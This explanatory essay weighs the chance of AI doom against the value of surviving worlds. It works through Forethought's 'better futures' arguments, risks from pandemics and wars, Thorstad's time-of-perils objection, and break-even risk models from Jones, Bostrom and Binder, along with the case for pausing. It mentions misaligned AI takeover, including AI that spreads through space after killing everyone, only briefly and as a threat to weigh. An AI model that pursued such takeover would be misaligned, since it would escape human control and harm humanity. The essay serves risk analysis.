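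Some readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* were less sure than MacAskill that fear of death would bring money and effort to work on survival. One noted that people spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing, even though ageing kills so many people. Another pointed out that a careful company that holds back is still in danger if a reckless one goes ahead. If these readers are right, that work will stay more neglected than he expects.

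Forethought gives several reasons why improving surviving worlds is harder:

- A single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for alignment research without anyone else's agreement. Deciding what rights AI systems should have, or who owns other star systems, requires laws and often treaties.
- Some people will actively resist. Owners of AI systems have an obvious interest in denying that the systems have rights.
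- Questions such as the ownership of distant stars will come up only after AI has already transformed research, so work done now may turn out to be irrelevant.
- New fields take years to become useful. In August 2025 the paper judged that this work looked better if human-level AI was at least three years away.

Forethought answers that problems seldom differ enormously in difficulty. It assumes that each doubling of effort solves the same additional share of a problem. If a doubling solves a tenth of an ordinary problem, it would take about a thousand times the present resources to make the same progress on a problem ten times as hard. Problems that hard are usually ones nobody knows how to begin. The paper adds that ten years ago work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics seemed just as hopeless to its writers, until researchers and new organisations proved them wrong. These examples are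 encouraging, though they include only fields that succeeded.

*The case for trying to make good futures better* (2026), by a writer at Forethought, goes further. It guesses that only about ten people work specifically on getting a near-best future, and argues that this alone makes the area worth exploring. It gives a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a near-best future given survival, and supposes that all other surviving futures are worth 1% as much. On those assumptions, the risk of extinction reduces expected value by as much as a fall of about 1.2 percentage points in the chance of a near-best future given survival. (The post gives 1.9, which doesn't follow from its assumptions.) But this is another measure of the size of the problems, and it doesn't show how anyone could change the chance of a near-best future by even one point.

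### Which way is better, and for how long

People who agree that surviving worlds need improving often disagree about what would improve them. For example, readers of MacAskill's post disagreed about legal rights for digital minds. One worried that people would lose control of society, and another replied that a world full of happy digital beings would be flourishing, whoever was in charge.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described a similar split. Some people think a great future must be recognisably human and carry on our values. Others think it must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to avoid obvious catastrophes, but they could work against each other once those are avoided.

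MacAskill said he was "really torn" over whether it is better to concentrate power or spread it. He strongly favours liberal, decentralised societies by default. But if the value of the future grows in proportion to resources, a real chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed acceptable one. This weakens the usual objection to putting one person in charge of distant star systems. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that many of its concrete proposals may be misguided or even harmful.

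Preventing extinction avoids some of these disputes, but one reader pointed out that survival can be bad too, if nobody ever solves wild animal suffering or if people create digital minds that suffer. This reader thought promoting flourishing was much more reliably good. Another replied that actions that reliably lead to flourishing are hard to find, and that preventing extinction often looks like one of the most reliable things people can do. MacAskill agreed with the first reader's main point but accepted that any particular attempt to bring about a flourishing future might backfire.

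Even a real improvement might not last. *The case for trying to make good futures better* gives the example of cave men trying to steer the world towards a near-best future. They would have been wasting their time, and perhaps we would be too. On this view, extinction is one of the few things people can affect now that will still matter in a million years.

Forethought points out that this reasoning doesn't support maxipok either. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, the rule should be to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity continues. Machines that killed everyone and spread through space would satisfy that rule, so the rule would give no reason to work on aligning AI. Few people who worry about AI takeover would accept that conclusion.

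The paper also argues that some changes could last as long as civilisation does, and it considers such a lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing exact copies of themselves and checking that their aims hadn't drifted. Star systems might be so easy to defend that the first division of space would be permanent. Events that seem temporary could also lead to lock-in. For example, a dictator with ten secure years might use them to gain twenty more, then develop AI that keeps the regime in power forever. Ord likewise says in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that if humanity's values become fixed at some stage, improvements made now could guide people for millions of years.

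Whether an improvement lasts depends on what kind of world we get if we avoid AI doom. If AI soon makes permanent institutions possible, work on values and laws now could matter for a very long time. If AI disappoints and the next century resembles the last one, we are more like cave men trying to shape the distant future, although ordinary reforms would still help people alive at the time.

### Pandemics and wars in the remainder

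Equating the remainder with near-utopia can also lead people to neglect dangers other than AI. If aligned superintelligence protects humanity against everything else, then pandemics and nuclear war hardly matter once AI has arrived safely. One reader of MacAskill's post expressed this view as "all you need to do is survive AI". The reader meant both aligning AI and preventing it from enabling a permanent dictatorship, so the claim applies to far fewer worlds than the whole remainder.

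There are serious arguments that civilisation could protect itself from catastrophe. MacAskill cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will probably fall towards zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detectors and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and small local factories could help an economy regrow after a disaster. Settlements in space would protect against disasters on any one planet, and AI systems could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

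All of these require people to build the technology and agree to use it. The remainder also contains worlds where advanced AI never arrives, and worlds where it does but rival governments don't trust one another. In those worlds new technology might add to the danger. Forethought's list of threats that could kill billions of people includes attacks by enormous numbers of drones, wholly artificial viruses and failed takeover attempts by misaligned AI.

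Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AI doom at 10% and thinks half of the remaining 90% consists of troubled worlds, in which other dangers carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year. Over a century, a troubled world would then have a 9.5% chance of existential catastrophe. Since troubled worlds have a 45% probability, they add about 4.3 percentage points to the total risk, bringing it to 14.3%. Someone who considered only AI would miss about 30% of that total.

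An annual risk of 0.1% is close to Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI, which total about 9% over a century. The table shows how many points humanity would lose under other assumptions.

| Existential risk a year in troubled worlds | A quarter of the remainder is troubled | Half is troubled | Three-quarters is troubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 2.1 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
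| 0.5% | 8.9 | 17.7 | 26.6 |

If the risk is at the top of this range and troubled worlds make up half the remaining probability, other dangers threaten humanity more than AI does. If the risk is at the bottom, concentrating on AI is a reasonable simplification. Either way, the forecaster needs to estimate how much of the remaining probability belongs to troubled worlds.

Existential catastrophes would be only a small part of the harm. Suppose nine out of ten catastrophes in these worlds kill huge numbers of people without destroying humanity's future. The risk of some catastrophe would then be 1% a year, and the chance of at least one in a century would be 63%. Humanity would lose its future in 4.3 percentage points of the probability, and would suffer a catastrophe and recover in another 24. All of these points are part of the 90% left over by a p(doom) of 10%.

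Forethought argues that these disasters matter for the long-run future even if humanity recovers. A nuclear war could destroy many of today's democracies, and Forethought suspects that the world is more democratic now than it would be in most replays of history. Survivors might also be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to moral argument. Threats such as pandemics are far more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone, so their effect on the quality of the future could be as important as the risk of extinction.

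Preparation may limit that damage. One reader of MacAskill's post proposed preparing backup sources of food, heat and electricity, such as generators powered by vehicles that run on wood gas. The reader argued that a country that expects to starve will probably ban food exports and fight over what is left, while one that knows everyone can eat has a reason to cooperate. These preparations save lives whether or not a forecaster is right about the far future.

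Human extinction by other means can be less final than AI takeover. A virus that killed every human might spare other species, which would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve intelligence. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that some of them would build a civilisation. By its measure, some extinctions therefore leave a chance of a valuable future, though this matters very little to anyone who cares mainly about people.

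### If the danger never falls

Preventing AI doom now seems most valuable if a long and safe future follows. The philosopher David Thorstad drops that assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward*. He uses a series of models to show that the pessimism of people who put existential risk this century at about 20% often makes reducing that risk less valuable. He thinks the best way to avoid this result is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now and will soon become very low, but he calls the hypothesis questionable.

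A simple model shows why later risk matters so much. Suppose every century is worth the same amount and the risk this century is 20%. The expected number of centuries humanity survives is then the 80% chance of surviving this one, divided by the risk in each later century.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries, with 20% risk now | Expected centuries, with no risk now | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
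| 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 20% a century, removing all of this century's risk gains humanity one century on average, because some other catastrophe will probably come soon afterwards. If the risk falls to 0.01% a century after this one, removing this century's 20% gains 2,000 times as much. People who say that preventing AI doom would secure an astronomically valuable future are therefore assuming that later risk will become tiny.

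The case for reducing this century's risk doesn't require certainty that later risk will fall. If there is a 50% chance that later risk falls to 0.01% a century and a 50% chance that it stays at 20%, removing this century's risk still gains about 1,000 centuries in expectation. Shulman uses similar reasoning to argue that a civilisation with a better-than-even chance of becoming safe has a very long life expectancy. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on how likely the time of perils is. To remove most of the value in this example, he would have to be well over 99% confident that lasting safety won't come.

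A related objection is that surviving this century doesn't amount to lasting safety. MacAskill replied that high risk in later centuries reduces the value of work on survival and work on quality in the same proportion, so the ratio of 36 stays the same. He added that work to lower later risk, such as helping people make wiser collective decisions, looks more like improving surviving worlds than preventing the next catastrophe.

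Thorstad's argument therefore points towards making surviving worlds safe. The earlier forecaster expects half the remainder to be troubled. Suppose the troubled worlds keep their risk of 0.1% a year indefinitely, so they last another 1,000 years on average, while the protected ones last a million. Moving one percentage point of probability from doom to the remainder, split evenly, gains about 5,000 expected years. Moving one point from troubled worlds to protected ones gains almost 10,000, but only the first change would lower the forecaster's p(doom).

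The quality of those years still matters. A reader of MacAskill's post pointed out that people could achieve lasting safety through mass surveillance like that in *1984*. This model would count such a world as a complete success, even though that world might be worth very little under the two-factor model.

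## Mistakes in deciding how much risk to accept

Governments and companies also have to decide whether to build superintelligence at all, and how soon. Amodei described something like a bet when he gave a 25% chance of disaster and a 75% chance of things going really well. Whether anyone should take it depends on the odds, what humanity could gain, and what it would have if it refused. Someone who assumes that the whole 75% leads to the best outcome may accept too much risk.

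### The break-even risk

Let doom be worth 0, and let p be its probability if people go ahead. Let v be the value of not going ahead, and V the average value of the surviving worlds. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p) × V on average, which is more than v only if p is below 1 − v/V, the break-even risk or cut-off.

Suppose life without advanced AI is worth 1, a utopia is worth 2 and doom is worth 0. If every surviving world is a utopia, the highest acceptable risk of doom is 50%, so a 25% risk is acceptable. If instead 30% of surviving worlds are utopias, 50% are about as good as life today and 20% are troubled worlds worth a quarter as much as life today, their average value is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.05, or 1.15. The cut-off then falls to about 13%, and a 25% risk is nearly twice that.

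The division matters less when utopia is worth more. If utopia is worth ten times as much as today's world and a troubled world is worth half as much as today's, the same 30/50/20 split makes V 3.6. The cut-off is then 72%, compared with 90% if every outcome other than doom were a utopia, so a 25% risk is acceptable either way.

The p in the formula is the chance of doom if people go ahead, which can differ a lot from a headline p(doom). Anna and Ben, the imaginary forecasters, both put extinction at 10%, but Anna gives it a 40% chance if someone builds superintelligence, while Ben gives it 10%. With a cut-off of 13%, Ben should go ahead and Anna should refuse. Most of Anna's other 90% consists of worlds where nobody builds superintelligence. She gets those worlds by refusing the bet, so they don't count as gains from taking it.

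Refusing now may also leave people free to go ahead later. If humanity could wait fifty years without losing anything, then go ahead at a 5% risk with surviving worlds just as good, v would be 95% of V and the cut-off today would be only 5%.

The cut-off also differs between people. Suppose an AI company's owners would be ten times better off in the surviving worlds and everyone else would be no better off. The owners' cut-off would be 90% and everyone else's would be zero, but the owners' decision would put everyone at risk.

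### Jones's model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) derives a cut-off of the same form, 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI), where U is the total wellbeing of everyone alive now and later, with later years counting for less. In the model, adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk that every human dies. If humanity survives, consumption per person either grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or jumps to infinity. The death rate either stays at 1% a year or falls to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

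The cut-off depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, however much consumption grows. Jones sets the ceiling by valuing a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption.

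With γ close to 1, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 35%. The cut-off drops to 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3, and even infinite consumption would raise these figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Longer lives make more difference because their value isn't capped in the way the value of extra consumption is. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off for 10% growth rises to 29% when γ is 2.

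In a simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. It should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk. At a 1% risk, that ratio is 10. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, so with γ at 1 the AI should run for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, at a total risk of one in three. At a 2% risk, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never run the AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

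Both models assume that all surviving worlds are alike and that every survivor gets the benefits. Suppose instead that only 30% of surviving worlds get them, 50% go on as they would have without AI, and in the other 20% growth stops and the death rate doubles to 2% a year. The table applies Jones's formula to this mixture, with the death rate halved in the best worlds.

| γ | Consumption in the best worlds | Cut-off if every surviving world is the best kind | Cut-off with the mixture |
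|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | grows 10% a year | 57% | 24% |
| 2 | grows 10% a year | 29% | 4% |
| 3 | grows 10% a year | 27% | 3% |
| 1.01 | becomes infinite | 95% | 85% |
| 2 | becomes infinite | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | becomes infinite | 27% | 4% |

A 25% risk is acceptable in every row if all the survivors get the benefits, but in only one row with the mixture. If AI brings growth but no fall in the death rate, and γ is 2, the mixture is worth less than life without AI, even with infinite consumption in the best worlds. The gamble would then not be worth taking even with no risk of extinction.

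The division matters much less in another of Jones's cases, which gives the future more weight. If AI leads to infinite consumption and halves the death rate, the best surviving worlds are worth about 11 times as much as life without AI, partly because the population keeps growing. With γ at 2, the cut-off is 91%, and the mixture lowers it only to 75%.

Jones did not set out to decide whether to shut AI down. He points out that in his model a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. Those people would set a lower cut-off for acceptable risk.

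### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great advance in medicine everyone alive today will die, most of them within a few decades. Aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases, reverse ageing, and help prevent wars and engineered plagues.

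Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Going ahead would lengthen the average life unless the risk of everyone dying exceeded 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom thinks the 1,400-year estimate is conservative, because superintelligence could also reduce the accidents and infections that kill 20-year-olds. If AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

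This is the strongest argument for accepting a high p(doom). It doesn't require anyone to care about distant galaxies, only to want their parents and children to live, as most people do. It also holds up well when the remaining probability is divided between good, mediocre and troubled worlds, as long as people value a year in the distant future as much as one now. The table uses the same 30/50/20 split and assumes 40 years of life left in the mediocre worlds and 20 in the troubled ones. Its second and third rows use the 3% yearly discount that Bostrom adopts in several of his models.

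| Life in the best surviving worlds | Cut-off if every surviving world is the best kind | Cut-off with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, later years count fully | 97% | 91% |
| 1,400 years, each later year counts 3% less | 44% | 15% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good as life now, each later year counts 3% less | 72% | 42% |
| 60 years, later years count fully | 33% | 5% |

Bostrom also tries versions in which extra years matter less the longer a life already is. He notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. These versions favour waiting longer, but not dramatically longer.

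His p(doom) is the chance of extinction, so the remainder also includes worlds where AI takes over and lets people live. He suggests that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, since such an AI is far from certain to kill everyone. That follows only if enough of the survivors get something like the 1,400 years. An AI that spared people but did nothing for their health would leave them with the 40 years they have left now, or fewer.

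Bostrom recommends waiting to launch in some cases. In one model, safety research lowers the risk over time. If it removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Starting from 25%, that takes a little under three years.

That model probably overstates the harm of short waits. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which works out to 40 more years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people, because most people are too young to be likely to die soon. With 0.75% in the same formula, launch should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. The people waiting would get older and die at a higher rate, so the right threshold is somewhat higher, but the wait from a starting risk of 25% would still be roughly a decade.

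In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once developers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause for months or a few years before full release. Safety tests help if people are willing to launch early when a system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing.

People also differ in how much they gain from faster AI development. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. Haggstrom, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, should gain more from speed than a young person, but he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

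In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic said the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" but predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a reason to accelerate. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a sound moral view, so its implications are worth working out. Bostrom warns in the note that opens the forum copy, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he left out the long-run future of humanity, and he says in the paper that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

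Counting future generations can greatly change how much risk is acceptable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AI against the other existential dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques may not always make the world safer.

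### What a delay can buy

Jones mentions the option of waiting until AI is safer but leaves it out of his calculations. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. After he corrected an error in his code, the results showed that a pause is worthwhile in some cases where the original results had not. Most arguments for delay, like Bostrom's, treat its benefit as a lower p(doom), but delay could also improve the worlds where doom is avoided.

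In the earlier case, utopia is worth twice today's world, doom has a 25% chance and the remainder is worth 1.15 on average. Going ahead is worth 0.86, less than the 1 that people would get by refusing. If several years of safety research cut the risk of doom to 20% and changed nothing else, going ahead would be worth 0.92, which is still too little. If people also used those years to agree on how to share power and wealth, and the remainder became 45% utopia, 45% like today and 10% troubled, its average value would rise to 1.375. Going ahead would then be worth 1.10, more than refusing.

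These figures ignore the people who die during the delay. For someone who counts only people now alive, a year's wait means that about 0.75% fewer of them live to see superintelligence. Suppose doom has a 25% chance and 30% of surviving worlds offer very long lives. Waiting a year gives the same expected number of people those lives if it lowers the risk of doom to about 24.4%, or if the risk stays at 25% and the share of surviving worlds with very long lives rises to just over 30.2%. Both changes are small, but nobody can measure them in advance.

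Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for more time mainly because it would lower risk. He believes an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four uses for the time, all of them safety work: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), and testing. He comes closest to the second benefit when he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing". He doesn't say which decisions the public should make before the technology arrives.

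In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that people's choices change the risk, so they must ask how to build AI as well as whether to. Choices also change how the remaining probability divides, since laws and agreements affect how many surviving worlds are good ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong about that, safe AI alone won't produce the benefits that justify the risk.

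Anthropic's own delay is short. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks and imposed a 14-day wait before using a new model to research the abilities of the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. People could also use those years to settle questions about power and ownership.

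A delay can make the remainder worse, too. Several of the dangers on Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire concern the kind of world that follows:

- Governments might build a system of control to enforce the pause, and the world might become more totalitarian.
- An exemption for national security might move AI work into the armed forces, with less openness and a greater risk of a coup.
- A recession might lead people to see life as a fight over limited resources.
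- A short pause might become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits.

Amodei also calls stopping or pausing undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. These objections don't make delay a mistake in general, but a pause that lowered p(doom) by five points while doubling the share of troubled worlds could leave people worse off.

### Treating the remainder as ordinary life

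The opposite mistake is to assume that if doom doesn't happen, life will go on as before. V then equals v, the cut-off is zero, and no risk is worth taking. Comparisons with Russian roulette and dangerous flights encourage this assumption. Accepting a 10% risk of extinction would be insane if the other 90% only kept things as they are, but that isn't why people propose to build superintelligence.

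Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He heads a company that sells AI, but he also has a personal reason to take the harm of delay seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A forecaster who leaves such cures out of the remaining probability treats deaths that AI could prevent as unavoidable.

The opposite mistake is to treat the world without AI as safer than it is. Suppose that Ord's estimate of a 9% risk per century from dangers other than AI reduces the value of not going ahead from 1 to 0.91, and that superintelligence would remove those dangers in every surviving world. With a remainder worth 1.15, the cut-off rises from 13% to 21%, so a 15% risk would become acceptable but a 25% risk would still be too high.

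Even a small chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a large risk. If people live Bostrom's 1,400 years in some surviving worlds and the 40 years they would have had anyway in the rest, accepting a 25% risk of extinction lengthens the average life as long as about 1% of surviving worlds offer the longer lives. That calculation counts later years fully. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the share has to be at least 42% for the risk to be worth accepting. Two people who agree on the risk and on how the remaining probability divides could therefore still disagree about accepting it, because one of them cares less about years far in the future.
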